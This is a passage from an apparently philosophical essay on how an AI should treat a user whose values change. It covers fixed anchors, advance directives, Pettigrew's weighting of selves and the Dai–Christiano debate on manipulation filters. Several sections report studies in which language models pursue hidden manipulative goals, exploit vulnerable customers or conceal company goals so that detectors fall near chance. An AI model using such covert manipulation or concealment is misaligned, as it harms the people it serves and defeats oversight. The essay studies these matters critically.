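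Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that if promises belong to selves, one self can't bind another. The young man has given away land that his later self will inherit, and he has no more right to do that than to give away a stranger's land. Beck adds that the wife will also have changed over about twenty years, so by the same reasoning she may no longer be the person who made the promise. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories and projects, so he still has at least some right to release her from the promise.

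If the nobleman had relied on an AI with a fixed anchor, he would not have had to worry that it, like his wife, might change over those twenty years. But Beck's other two objections apply to any such anchor, because the earlier self decides what happens to money and time that will belong to the later self.

Now suppose the young heir despises the peasants. He signs a document that will evict them when he inherits, and he makes his wife promise never to revoke it, because he has seen other landowners relent. Over the years he gets to know the families, becomes ashamed of himself, and begs her to tear it up. This case has every feature Parfit relies on, since the heir regarded his convictions as essential to him, foresaw that he might lose them, and asked his wife to disregard the man he would become. Yet few people would want her to keep this promise.

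A defender of Parfit could say that a promise to do something wrong doesn't bind anyone, so the wife is free to break it. This may well be true, but it relies on a judgment about the eviction and doesn't show which self has authority. A more promising difference is that the nobleman foresaw a particular source of bias. Keeping the estates would make him rich, and his later opinion matched his interests, whereas the bigot's change of heart brought him no such advantage. An AI could reasonably be more suspicious of changes that benefit the person. But an addict's recovery also benefits him, and that shouldn't count against it.

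### Advance directives in dementia

Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser debated advance directives, a real form of anchoring. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described two years earlier. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches, painted the same picture again and again, and seemed remarkably happy. Dworkin imagines that before her illness she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease if she became demented. If she now catches pneumonia, should her doctors give her antibiotics?

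Dworkin thinks they should respect the directive. People have what he calls experiential interests, in enjoying themselves and avoiding pain, and critical interests, in making their lives a success by their own standards. Margo can still enjoy a sandwich, but she can no longer form a view of what would make her life as a whole go well. Her last competent judgement therefore still stands, and treating her would violate it.

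Dresser replied in 1995 that many people take life as it comes and don't much mind whether it forms a coherent whole. Someone who signs such a directive also has a poor idea of what dementia will be like for her, and might have decided differently had she known how contented she would be. Dresser thinks doctors should give more weight to the patient in front of them, who has an interest in continuing a life she enjoys. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska later took a position between the two, arguing that many patients with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely want them, long after they have lost the ability to plan.

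Even if Dworkin is right about Margo, his argument gives little support to fixed anchors for everyone else, because it depends on the later self being unable to reconsider. The Russian nobleman could reconsider, and so could the woman who changed her mind between 30 and 45. A competent patient can normally revoke a directive at any time. The main exceptions concern temporary illness. In some places, a person with bipolar disorder can sign a directive consenting to treatment that she expects to refuse during a manic episode, and she can reconsider it once she is well.

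Treatment preferences also change fairly often. Reviewing the evidence in *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (2014), Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues found that more than 70% of preferences stayed the same over time in 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures. Seriously ill patients were more consistent than healthier older people, and wishes to refuse a treatment were more stable than wishes to receive one. Some of the changes may only be wavering like that Kiley and Vaisey found in social surveys. But a directive that a healthy person signs and forgets has a fair chance of misstating at least one of her later wishes.

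People may not notice that their preferences have changed. When Sharman, Garry and colleagues (2008) questioned older adults twice, a year apart, most of those whose preferences had changed wrongly remembered that they had always held the new ones. An AI with a dated record could at least tell such a person that she has changed her mind. She might want to know this whichever view she then chose.

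### Giving every self some weight

Both sides in these disputes tend to ask which self should decide. Pettigrew proposes instead that a person should take all her selves into account. She rates an option by what each of them would think of it and averages the ratings:

value of option = Σᵢ αᵢ × (value that self i gives to the option's result)

The weights αᵢ add up to 1. A fixed anchor gives all the weight to the self on the anchor date, while an AI that follows current wishes gives it all to the present self. Pettigrew's rule also allows the weight to be split among several selves.

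The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it strange to give past desires any weight. Pettigrew disagrees. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician, but she also stayed in to study while her friends went out, so that she would have a choice of careers. Then she lost interest in music and took up physics. Her earlier selves' sacrifices won her a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she owes their wishes some consideration, though she would owe them nothing if the benefit were unjust. By that standard, an older John Newton owed little to his younger self, who had made money for him as a slave-ship captain.

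Giving all selves equal weight, like the real-time objective, rewards an AI for making people easier to satisfy. Aneri, another of Pettigrew's characters, must choose between working in conservation and joining the police. All her selves would rate conservation at 6. Her past and present selves rate police work at 2, but police training would change her values, and her future self would rate it at 18. With equal weights, police work averages (2 + 2 + 18) ÷ 3 ≈ 7.3, which is higher than conservation's 6. Police work scores higher whenever her future self has more than (6 − 2) ÷ (18 − 2) = 1/4 of the total weight.

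Pettigrew suggests giving less weight to selves whose values are further from those of the present self. He applies this to Fernando, who can sign a binding agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but expects that by the time he retires he will prefer to leave the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks he should sign. A stronger objection from the older Fernando wouldn't change this, because it would mean his values had moved further and should count for less.

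The difficulty for an AI is that closeness depends on which self measures it. The young nobleman and the landowner he will become give each other equally little weight, as do the bigot and his repentant older self. Pettigrew considers giving no weight to a self with impermissible values, such as one who has come to value oppression. This would disqualify the bigot, but it again relies on a moral judgment of his views. Pettigrew says that the few firm limits on the weights are closer to moral requirements than to rational ones.

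He also imagines a group of people who take turns making decisions for everyone, and argues that each must consider the others' preferences on their turn. He compares this to a single life, in which power passes from earlier selves to later ones. With a fixed anchor, power stays with the self of the anchor date. By the same reasoning, a woman who sets an anchor at 30 owes some consideration to her later selves, who will have to live under it, but she gives them none.

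Suppose her AI uses weights instead. At 30 she would have rated giving away half her wealth at −10, and at 45 she rates it at +6, with keeping it rated 0 at both ages. If only these two selves count, the AI makes the gift as long as the weight on her younger self is below 6 ÷ 16, or 3/8. But like a fixed anchor, these weights don't depend on how she came to her new view. To make them depend on that, the AI would first have to find out whether she had reasoned her way to the view or someone had manipulated her into it.

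## Whether an AI can tell growth from capture

If an AI could tell whether the woman of 45 had reasoned her way to her new view or a persuader had led her to it, it would make the gift in the first case and refuse in the second. It could then protect her from manipulation without overriding her own judgement. An AI that can't tell will sometimes serve a manipulator if it follows her new view, and sometimes override her judgement if it keeps to her old one. The worse it is at telling the two cases apart, the more errors it will make under either policy.

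To sort them, it needs a test that separates legitimate changes from capture, and enough evidence to apply that test.

### Judging the new view, or asking one of the selves

The AI could judge only the content of the new view and accept the change if the new view is better, but it would already have to know which view is better. If its designers tell it, it will repeat their mistakes. An AI built by Liverpool slave traders in 1750 would have classed John Newton's later abolitionism as corruption. An AI that judges only content would also accept any manipulation that had a good result. A charity could terrify the woman into handing over her savings, and the AI would not object as long as the charity spent the money sensibly.

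Another possibility is to accept only changes that the earlier self would have approved, but this is close to a fixed anchor and would block much of the same growth. Asking each self to approve only the next small step is more flexible, but a series of approved steps can add up to a change that would have horrified the first self. In one thought experiment, somebody offers a peaceful man a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% more like a murderer. He accepts, because he will still be almost entirely peaceful and could do a lot of good with the money. He is then slightly less troubled by the offer of a second pill, and even less troubled by a third, so he keeps accepting.

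The later self's approval is even less reliable, because a captured person gives it too, as Carroll and colleagues' Bob did. The AI could make this test stricter by telling the person exactly what caused her to change and then asking again whether she approves. That would expose a persuader who had lied about who was paying him, but it would not help a recruit whose sect had taught him to see his sleepless nights as purification.

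### Changes that a person can steer

The remaining candidate is how the change came about. The researcher Nora Ammann (2023) opened a series of essays on AI and changing values with *1. Premise one*, which claims that human values are malleable. She goes on to argue that some changes are legitimate and others are not, depending on how they happen. She borrows the word "legitimate" from political philosophy, where a government can be legitimate because of how it came to power, whatever one thinks of its policies.

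Her main examples concern jazz, so that the moral worth of the new taste doesn't affect the comparison. Daniel is bored by jazz but suspects that he is missing something. He spends weeks listening closely and going to concerts, and gradually comes to love it. Elsa also comes to love jazz, but only because she joined a cult that venerates it and uses psychological pressure and drugs to make its members feel the same. Most people would object to how Elsa's taste changed but not to how Daniel's did.

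Ammann suggests two features explain this. Daniel directed the change himself, and he could have slowed, stopped or redirected it at any point. Elsa may have gone to her first meetings freely, but the cult's methods then took that control away.

In a third, harder case, Finley has no particular interest in jazz until a recommendation system starts suggesting videos about it, and within weeks Finley is obsessed. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley didn't go looking for jazz either, and the system serves its owner's profits and may encourage compulsive watching. Ammann concludes that the change is only partly legitimate.

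Her account fits Daniel better than it fits many cases of moral growth. Rob Portman, for example, rethought same-sex marriage without setting out to, after his son told him something he hadn't expected to hear and couldn't forget. If legitimacy required a person to start the process deliberately, Portman's change would look less legitimate than that of a recruit who joined a cult hoping it would transform him. The ability to stop or redirect the process is the more useful of her two features, because Portman could still consult anyone he liked and reach a different conclusion.

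Even that feature can exclude changes people would want. A person might endorse a change both before and after it, yet be unable to turn back safely partway through, as when crossing a hanging bridge. Ammann accepts that her criterion would sometimes rule out good outcomes. For instance, it would forbid pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful, unless people had some way to back out. She thinks giving up legitimacy would risk much worse. She calls the account a starting point and plans to test it on parenting and education, where people shape children who have not chosen the process and often can't leave it.

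An AI using this test would accept honest mistakes as well as growth, as it should if the aim is to leave people in charge of their own values.

### The harm of blocking a legitimate change

If the AI wrongly blocks a legitimate change in a person's values, it might seem to have done no harm, because she keeps values she once held sincerely.

Ammann argues that a person who is prevented from revising her own values has lost a freedom. A society that stopped people from pursuing new values, whether systematically or at whim, would be authoritarian even if it left their present values alone. It would subject them to arbitrary power and prevent them from shaping their own lives. Someone who wants to be able to revise her own values also has reason to protect that ability in others. She would want it protected if she had to choose a society's rules without knowing her place in it. Another argument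 comes from John Stuart Mill's defence of free speech. People have often been wrong about what is right and valuable, so they should keep the means to change their best current view even while acting on it.

These arguments apply most clearly when somebody else imposes the restriction. The woman chose her own anchor at 30, so one could say that the AI is only respecting her self-determination. But for decades afterwards, that choice prevents her from deciding again what her AI should serve.

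Fixed values can also make mistakes harder to notice. Ammann builds here on C. Thi Nguyen's work on simplified values, such as a step count that replaces a concern for health. People attend to what they value, and when they define a value precisely, they also define what they can ignore. A school that measures success by grades will notice a fall in grades sooner than a fall in curiosity. Nobody states their values perfectly the first time, so people need to notice and correct what they left out, but a more precise statement draws their attention away from those omissions.

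An AI could make this worse by pursuing the stated values more efficiently. A recruiter reading job applications may come across an unusual candidate and realise the firm has been looking for the wrong qualities. Software that scores applications against the existing criteria discards that candidate before anyone sees her. In another of Ammann's examples, George asks his AI assistant to suggest a new hobby. If it chooses whatever best fits his existing values, he is less likely to stumble on a hobby that would have given him new ones.

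An anchored AI that also chooses what its user reads and whom she meets would narrow her attention across much of her life. She might never change her mind, and both she and the AI could take this as a sign that her values at 30 had been right. But Ammann does not think explicit values always narrow people's attention. They make comparison possible, and she hopes well-designed AI could help people develop their values. An anchor that governed only a few large decisions would have little effect on the woman's attention.

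### Dai and Christiano on filtering messages

An AI can judge a process only if it knows what influenced the person and whether somebody arranged that influence. In 2021 Paul Christiano discussed this with Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI alignment, in the comments on Christiano's story about how AI might go wrong.

Dai asked how people could avoid manipulation without retreating into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs. Christiano expected that automated systems would read most messages before he did and tell him what each was meant to achieve. Strangers who wanted his attention might have to leave a deposit or accept legal liability, so the sender of an attack would be penalised even if the filter recognised it only afterwards.

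Dai then described an attacker who tells his AI to talk with Christiano, for years if necessary, until Christiano adopts some ideology and begins spreading it to friends. The AI avoids anything a filter would flag, and each message would look like part of an ordinary conversation about right and wrong.

Dai guessed that a filter would have to model what he would normally say and treat anything unusual as a sign that an attacker had compromised him. But honest people also change their minds, sometimes in ways the model wouldn't predict. A filter modelled on Newton's letters of 1750, for example, would have flagged his 1788 pamphlet against the slave trade. If Dai reached a surprising moral conclusion and wanted to discuss it, his own AI might warn him that Christiano's filter would flag what he said and might block him. He would then have a reason to keep it to himself. Collective moral progress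 would depend more on what the filters predicted and let through than on what people thought.

Dai added that bad filters might become permanent. People would need to work together to improve them, but the existing filters couldn't distinguish someone proposing an improvement from an attacker trying to weaken them.

Christiano replied that a filter should examine a message's likely effects instead of guessing whether its sender had been compromised. He thought recognising a manipulative message takes about as much skill as producing one. If an attacker writes many messages and picks the one most likely to sway Christiano, an equally able defender can read that message and predict the same effect. The defender can then counter the particular trick, for example by explaining why a tempting inference is false.

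Dai worried that the false step might be philosophical. Christiano and his AI might both be unable to find the error unless somebody works out which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to the truth in philosophy.

Christiano answered with a simple model. Let X be the judgement a person would reach after ideal deliberation, X′ the judgement she actually reaches, and X″ her AI's best estimate of X once it has seen X′. An attacker sends a message to distort X′, hoping to shift X″ as well. Christiano argued that if the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't push X″ in any direction he can predict, because the AI foresees the same distortion and gives X′ less weight.

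For example, suppose the woman's AI begins with a 50% estimate that she would support the cause after ideal deliberation. Suppose also that ordinary reading and argument would bring her to support it 80% of the time if she ideally would, and 20% of the time if she ideally wouldn't. When she announces her support, the AI's estimate rises to

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 80%.

Suppose instead that she has read a message so persuasive that she would support the cause 90% of the time in either case. Replacing both 0.8 and 0.2 with 0.9 gives 50%. Her support is then not evidence either way, so the AI has no more reason to make the gift than it had before. Unlike an AI with a fixed anchor, this one takes her new view into account, but it doesn't simply obey it.

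Christiano listed several ways reality is more complicated. Nobody has defined ideal deliberation. People may want an AI to defer to them in ways that go beyond treating their opinions as evidence. Other people's opinions are also evidence, but an attacker may know things about those people that the defender doesn't.

In the hard case, an attacker drafts several replies that an honest person might plausibly have written, and always sends the one that most favours his ideology. A capable defender can see that each reply favours it, and will eventually notice that they all do. But it never sees the discarded drafts, so it can't tell whether somebody is selecting the replies or whether honest discussion simply leads to that conclusion. Christiano thought this could happen only where the right answer depends on things that other people know and the user and her AI don't, or where the AI is supposed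 to defer to a discussion that includes other people.

Moral growth often depends on knowledge that people have to get from others. Few members of Parliament had been aboard a slave ship, so they relied on people like Newton, whose pamphlet the abolition committee sent them. A filter on the members' post would have encountered a stream of evidence that was true, though it pointed in one direction and somebody had selected it for its effect.

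Christiano said manipulation might be too hard a problem for civilisation to cope with, although it didn't seem especially hard in principle. He compared it to computer security. He also hoped people could postpone most difficult moral deliberation until a safer time.

### What experiments on detection measure

Christiano's defender has to predict how a message will affect its reader. Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. In the study, 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with an AI. In most versions, the AI had a hidden aim, either harmful or well-meant. Participants rated their agreement with a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

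Existing methods for detecting manipulation gave almost no indication of how far people's ratings had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated with the movement, and only weakly, at 0.14. When Shen and colleagues asked four models to predict the later rating from the conversation and the earlier rating, predicted and actual change correlated at 0.38 to 0.46, so the predictions accounted for at most about a fifth of the variation between people. They were least accurate when the AI had a well-meant aim and knew personal details about the user, which might also be true of an AI that was helping someone grow.

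The study tested older models, including GPT-4o, and newer ones may predict better. The result also doesn't refute Christiano, since an attacker using the same models would have been just as unsure of succeeding. But participants gave their second rating straight after the conversation, so the study can't show whether a model could predict the effect of years of influence.

Counting manipulative tactics is another way to judge a process. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound arguments. In studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they instructed Google's Gemini 3 Pro to pursue a hidden goal. They told one version to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to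 fear and guilt, and the other not to deceive people or invent facts.

In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the first version's replies contained such tactics, compared with 8.8% of the second's, yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the frequency of manipulative tactics does not consistently predict success. An AI that counted the appeals to fear in its user's messages could report how others had treated her, but it couldn't infer from the count that they had caused her new view.

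Detecting the tactics is also difficult. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, studied assistants that companies deploy to advise customers. In one scenario, an airline customer who is very short of money must choose between a $150 voucher and a $420 refund. With no instructions either way, the model always recommended the refund. When the airline told it to promote the voucher, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher.

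Jiang and colleagues collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and tested whether software that saw only the conversation could distinguish replies that exploited the customer's situation from ordinary sales talk. The best of their trained detectors was right 83% of the time, while language models without special training averaged at most 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability absent from their training. They also missed more exploitation when the customer really was vulnerable, perhaps because comforting someone and exploiting her can involve similar words.

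Detecting whether a company had set a hidden goal was harder still. Jiang and colleagues scored detectors by how often they ranked a reply with a hidden goal above one without. When the company told the assistant to conceal its goal, detectors trained only on openly pursued goals scored 53% on unfamiliar models, close to chance. Two people each judged 50 concealed cases; one got 56% right and the other 66%. Adding examples of concealment to the training raised the detectors' score to 84%. This somewhat supports Christiano's view that a defender can keep up if it knows the attacker's methods, but some methods will always be new to a filter.

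The replies came from single, invented exchanges with two options, and nobody measured whether they would have persuaded a customer. A change of mind over fifteen years would be much harder to judge. Even if an AI could judge such changes with 83% accuracy, many of the changes it flagged as capture would be legitimate if capture were uncommon. If 10 of every 100 changes were captures, it would catch about 8 of them but also flag about 15 of the 90 legitimate changes, so about two thirds of its refusals would block a legitimate change.

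An AI that suspects manipulation could warn the person and leave the decision to her. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels that named the AI's tactics and explained what it might be trying to achieve. The beliefs of those who saw labels moved 78% less towards the AI's aim than the beliefs of those who saw none.

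But the labels came from the manipulative AI's own plans, which a real defender would not see. When Smith and colleagues tried a classifier that read only the conversation, its agreement with two human annotators was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The annotators reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation. Because every participant talked to a manipulative AI, the experiment also can't show whether mistaken warnings would have led people to reject honest advice, which is how such a system would obstruct growth.

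### Reasoning with the person about the change

Besides filtering messages, the AI can ask the person why she changed. The philosopher Benjamin Lang proposes this in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) for AI advisers that help people live by their own values. Such an adviser would keep one model of who the user is and another of who he would like to be, and give advice that brings the two closer together.

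Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks an AI adviser whether to eat a meat dish his host has cooked. The adviser refers to his vegetarian ideal, and he replies that he doesn't recognise himself in it. Lang calls the adviser's difficulty the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold him to the values he started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever ideal he has now.

Lang sees three possible explanations for the reply. The adviser may have misunderstood the man from the beginning, the man may really have changed, or he may still hold the ideal but deny it because his will is weak or he doesn't know himself well. If he says he never cared about vegetarianism, the adviser probably misunderstood him, and if he says he no longer cares, he has probably changed. But a man making excuses for himself will also say one of these two things.

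To tell growth from capture, the adviser and the user reason together. Each must be able to explain their position, and the adviser expects values to stay the same unless something has changed them. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is abrupt, large and poorly explained than when it is small and has an obvious cause. The user has to prove only that the new values are now his, not that they are right. If the evidence remains unclear, the adviser leaves its models as they are and waits.

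Suppose an adviser tells a committed utilitarian that he should give away his spare wealth, and he answers that utilitarianism is too demanding. The adviser might ask what he felt when he heard the advice, and whether he had met demanding standards before. Feeling that he has betrayed himself suggests weakness of will, while finding the old ideal foreign suggests that he has really changed. Lang treats such signs as evidence, but thinks other facts could outweigh them, since Huckleberry Finn felt guilty about helping Jim and was right to help him.

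These questions could reveal a good deal of self-deception, but Lang's three explanations don't include capture. The woman influenced by a persuasive system would truthfully say that she no longer held her old view, and the adviser would record a genuine change. She could meet a high standard of justification, because the persuader had given her reasons. Extra suspicion of abrupt changes wouldn't expose fifteen years of gradual pressure either, and it would count more against someone like Huck, who suddenly does the right thing and can't explain why.

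The philosopher Matthieu Queloz criticised the proposal on political grounds. He agrees with the political theorist Judith Shklar that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. The evil here is that powerful people could use personal advisers to manipulate those who depend on them. Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, replies that a properly personalised adviser takes in information only from its user, so outsiders can steer it only through the basic assumptions its designers build in. He grants that it would be hard to verify that a company had built it that way.

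Closing every other channel would stop a company from secretly adding its own goals. But it would leave open the attack that Christiano described, in which the persuader changes the user and the user then passes the change on to the adviser. The adviser can't close that route, because Lang wants users to stay open to outside influence, which they need in order to grow.

Queloz also fears that advisers would turn political problems into personal ones. A man troubled by the slave trade might get help with his distress but no encouragement to oppose the trade. Lang answers that this depends on the man's own aspirations, and that an adviser could help a politically minded user understand an injustice better. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination should take priority over helping people achieve their ideals, and that the public should be able to challenge the norms advisers apply. But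 he thinks an adviser that promoted civic duties its user didn't accept would no longer be personalised.

Their sharpest disagreement concerns the adviser's memory. Queloz points out that in an argument about what someone really values, the adviser can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". A person with an ordinary memory may find that hard to resist, even when the adviser is wrong. Lang thinks it should be hard to resist, because a person would be wise to take it seriously if thirty close friends and relatives, or a detailed diary, all suggested that his latest opinion was out of character.

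That is good advice for someone who may be acting on a mood. But anyone who gives up a conviction for the first time contradicts everything he has said about it before, and the longer he held it, the more earlier occasions the adviser can cite. When Newton first doubted the slave trade, an adviser with his letters and logbooks could have accurately shown him that he had been content in it for years.

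## Anchors that leave room for change

An AI that can't reliably tell growth from capture could still follow a rule that permits some changes of mind and not others. Several proposals of this kind fall between a fixed anchor and no anchor at all.

To compare them, suppose a Maryland planter sets up an AI in 1775 to run his estate and handle his letters. He holds 30 people in slavery and sees nothing wrong with it, though he would be ashamed to sell them away from their families. Over the next five years, two men try to influence him. A Quaker neighbour tells him that slavery is a sin, and he increasingly doubts that it is right. A slave dealer who often dines with him plays on his fear of debt. In 1780, the planter tells his AI either to free all 30 people or to sell them to the dealer, depending on which man has influenced him more.

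An AI with a fixed anchor to the person's 1775 preferences refuses both instructions, and an AI with no anchor carries out both. A better-designed AI would free the 30 people but refuse to sell them.

### Who he would have become without the AI

Carroll and colleagues include in their comparison an objective called natural shifts reward. A fixed anchor scores every action by the person's original preferences. This objective scores it by the preferences he would have had by then if the AI had done nothing:

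Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) R(θ; sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

As before, θ is the person's cognitive state and R is the reward he gives in that state. P is the probability that he would be in state θ at step t if the AI never acted, so the AI has to predict how his cognitive state would change without its influence.

This objective largely solves the problem for Bob, the man whose anchored AI kept him believing in conspiracy theories. In the model, Bob recovers as soon as the AI leaves him alone. An AI with this objective shows him conspiracy material one more time, because he starts out as a believer and his first score counts. Then it stops, because by the second step he would have recovered if the AI had left him alone.

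The weakness is that the AI gives up any improvement it could have helped with. Suppose there had been no Quaker neighbour, and the planter's doubts began with an antislavery pamphlet that the AI ordered for him. He would have had no doubts without the AI, so the AI would ignore them and refuse to free anyone. A therapy chatbot would face the same difficulty whenever its therapy worked.

The AI may still have a reason to change the person. Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life, and he keeps his ambition if nobody encourages him. An AI that follows his natural preferences therefore pushes him into poetry, as one with a fixed anchor does.

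The objective also does little to stop outsiders from influencing the person. The dealer would have dined with the planter even if the planter had no AI, so the AI treats the dealer's success in persuading him as part of his natural development and arranges the sale. The designer could instead base the objective on what the planter would have wanted without the dealer. But then the designer would have to decide whether to exclude the neighbour's influence too, and a rule about natural development was meant to avoid that judgement.

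Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter rule, constrained real-time reward. The AI serves the person's current preferences, but only in ways that leave the development of those preferences as it would have been:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | the AI's policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

This prevents the AI from manipulating the person, but also from teaching him anything that would change his mind. In most of their examples, the AI can't do better under this rule than doing nothing. The rule could stop the planter's AI from helping him, even though his doubts arose without the AI. If he would otherwise have kept putting off the paperwork, having the AI draw it up would probably change him further, because he would have to deal with 30 people as free workers and neighbours.

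### Acting only when every self agrees

Another of their proposals gives each version of the person a veto. A policy is unambiguously desirable if every cognitive state the person could reach rates it at least as highly as inaction:

expected total for θ under the policy ≥ expected total for θ under inaction, for every reachable θ

If several policies pass, the AI chooses one where switching to another passing policy could not make one self better off without making another worse off. The AI may still influence people, as long as none of their selves would be worse off than if the AI did not exist. Helping the planter improve his handwriting would probably pass.

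Bob's case shows how little the rule can permit. Suppose the AI shows him conspiracy material on k of H steps. Natural Bob gives this a total of 10(H − k) − 100k = 10H − 110k, compared with 10H for inaction, so he objects to even one showing. This is a good result if Bob never wanted the material. But Diana, the woman on the couch, has the same numbers, so her AI trainer never nudges her, however glad she would be of it afterwards. Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction may often be the only policy that passes, and suggest that developers should then reconsider whether to build the system at all.

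The rule also gives a veto to selves that nobody would defend. If the AI could turn a person into a fanatic, the fanatic counts as reachable and can block anything he dislikes. A more persuasive AI could turn a person into more different selves, each with a veto, so the rule would tend to allow it to do less.

The planter's AI would not free the 30 people he enslaves, because the planter of 1775 would object. It would not sell them either, because both the planter of 1775 and the planter with doubts would object. It would stop managing the tobacco harvest, because the planter with doubts would rather it did not help, whereas an AI with a fixed anchor would continue. It would not warn him about the dealer, because the planter the dealer had won over would object. The rule treats inaction as a neutral starting point, even though inaction leaves the 30 people in slavery.

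### Anchoring how a person changes

A person can also have wishes about how her views should change. In Carroll and colleagues' model, she can express these wishes only through the scores she gives the AI's actions. The researchers suggest that future models could let her score changes from one reward function to another. The planter of 1775 could then say which changes in himself he would accept.

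If he judged those changes only by where they led, the result would be close to a fixed anchor. He could instead judge them by how they came about. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that alignment mainly means regulating how AI systems influence the way people's preferences develop, rather than satisfying fixed preferences. In their view, a person's values should stay coherent as they change, and the changes should rest on good evidence and be ones the person endorses on reflection. The AI should limit manipulation and leave the person more able to act when uncertain.

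Suppose that in 1775 the planter tells the AI to accept any change of mind he reaches through reading and honest conversation with people who have nothing to gain from it, and to ignore anything he says out of fear. In 1780, the AI would free the 30 people, because the neighbour gains nothing, but it would refuse to sell them, because the dealer profits and has frightened him. Unlike the previous designs, this one gives the AI a reason to treat the two instructions differently, but only if it knows what each man said to the planter and why.

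Even so, the rule preserves the earlier self's opinion about whom to trust. If the planter had written that he would listen only to gentlemen of his own church, neither the Quaker's arguments nor anything he learned from the people he enslaved would count. Prejudice against a group usually includes a low opinion of its members' testimony, so such a rule can exclude the people best placed to correct the prejudice.

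A manipulator could also learn the rule and comply with it. The dealer might pay a respected friend of the planter's to argue for selling, so that the advice seemed disinterested. Or, before the anchor date, a sect could teach a recruit to distrust outsiders, and his own rule would later protect the sect.

Another difficulty, raised in Kanwal and Tran's review of research on preferences, is that asking people what they want partly shapes their answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even if the numbers are equivalent. An AI could ask the woman at 30 whether she wants protection from people who would change her mind, or whether she wants to remain able to learn from people who disagree with her. She might well say yes to both, but the two answers would produce very different anchors.

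They also separate preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. A designer could let the AI freely follow changes in wants and goals, and apply the rule only to commitments and values. This would prevent many needless refusals, but moral growth often occurs in those last two layers, where the rule would still apply.

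The person may later want to revise the rule. If she can do so freely, a persuader will start by getting her to change it. If she never can, she must live for the rest of her life with the idea of good reasoning she had at 30. A compromise is to let her amend the rule by a process the existing rule accepts, as a country amends its constitution. But a bad rule could still block its own correction. For example, a planter who trusted only his church could begin listening to Quakers only if his church advised it.

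### Waiting before a change takes effect

A simpler design makes the AI wait, perhaps for a year, before carrying out any large instruction, and then do so if the person still wants it. This protects people from decisions they make in panic or anger. If the dealer had relied on the planter's fear one evening after a bad harvest, the planter would probably cancel the sale within the year.

The AI could also adjust gradually. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model an AI that keeps a record M of a person's values V and moves the record part of the way towards V at each step:

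M(t + 1) = (1 − λ) M(t) + λ V(t)

If the learning rate λ is 0, the record never changes and is a fixed anchor. If λ is 1, the record is only one step out of date. At λ = 0.1, their usual setting, the record takes seven steps to cover half the distance to the person's new values after a sudden, lasting change, and 22 to cover 90%. If the person's values keep moving by v at each step, the record stays v/λ behind them, which is ten steps' worth of change at this setting.

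In this model, the AI also influences the person. It pulls her values towards its record with strength α, while she learns from her surroundings at a rate w. If social conditions change steadily, her own values end up behind them by

v(α + λ) ÷ (λw)

At the usual settings of α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05, and ignoring the influence of other people, she is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 if the AI exerted no pull. She may not notice the difference, because she and her AI still largely agree. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap".

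They also consider a society whose institutions follow average opinion. If institutions respond to people as fast as people learn, society changes more slowly than it would if conditions depended only on outside forces: half as fast with no pull from AI, and a third as fast with α equal to λ.

Every lag counts as a loss in these results because the best values in the model are the ones that fit current conditions. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting social change can be a moral duty. In a country turning to Nazism, being 40 steps behind would have been good. No one in these simulations tries to manipulate the users, so the results measure the drawbacks of a slow anchor but not the protection it gives against manipulation.

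A patient manipulator can wait out either kind of delay by keeping the person persuaded until the year is over or the record has moved far enough. The persuader who spent fifteen years on the woman would be willing to spend another. But a delay gives other people time to intervene. If her relatives had a 5% chance each month of discovering the scheme, they would have a 1 − 0.95¹² = 46% chance of discovering it within a year. A manipulator could lower that chance by isolating her from them, as sects often do.

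The planter's waiting mainly harms other people. Each of the 30 spends another year in slavery, and if the planter dies during that year, his heirs may keep them. The AI could reduce this harm by delaying only the steps that are hard to undo. It could stop buying slaves and start paying wages as soon as he asked. It would also have to avoid arguing for his old views during the year, because otherwise it might talk him out of his doubts before the deadline.

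Tomašev and colleagues propose an anchor that loosens when the person has fallen far behind current conditions and tightens again once she has caught up. In their simulations, this lets people adapt after a sudden change. The AI also has to update its record faster while the anchor is loose, or the old record pulls the person back when the anchor tightens. A real AI would need some way to judge whether conditions had changed. A manipulator who could convince it that conditions had changed would loosen the anchor just when the person most needed it.

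### Waiting until a dangerous period has passed

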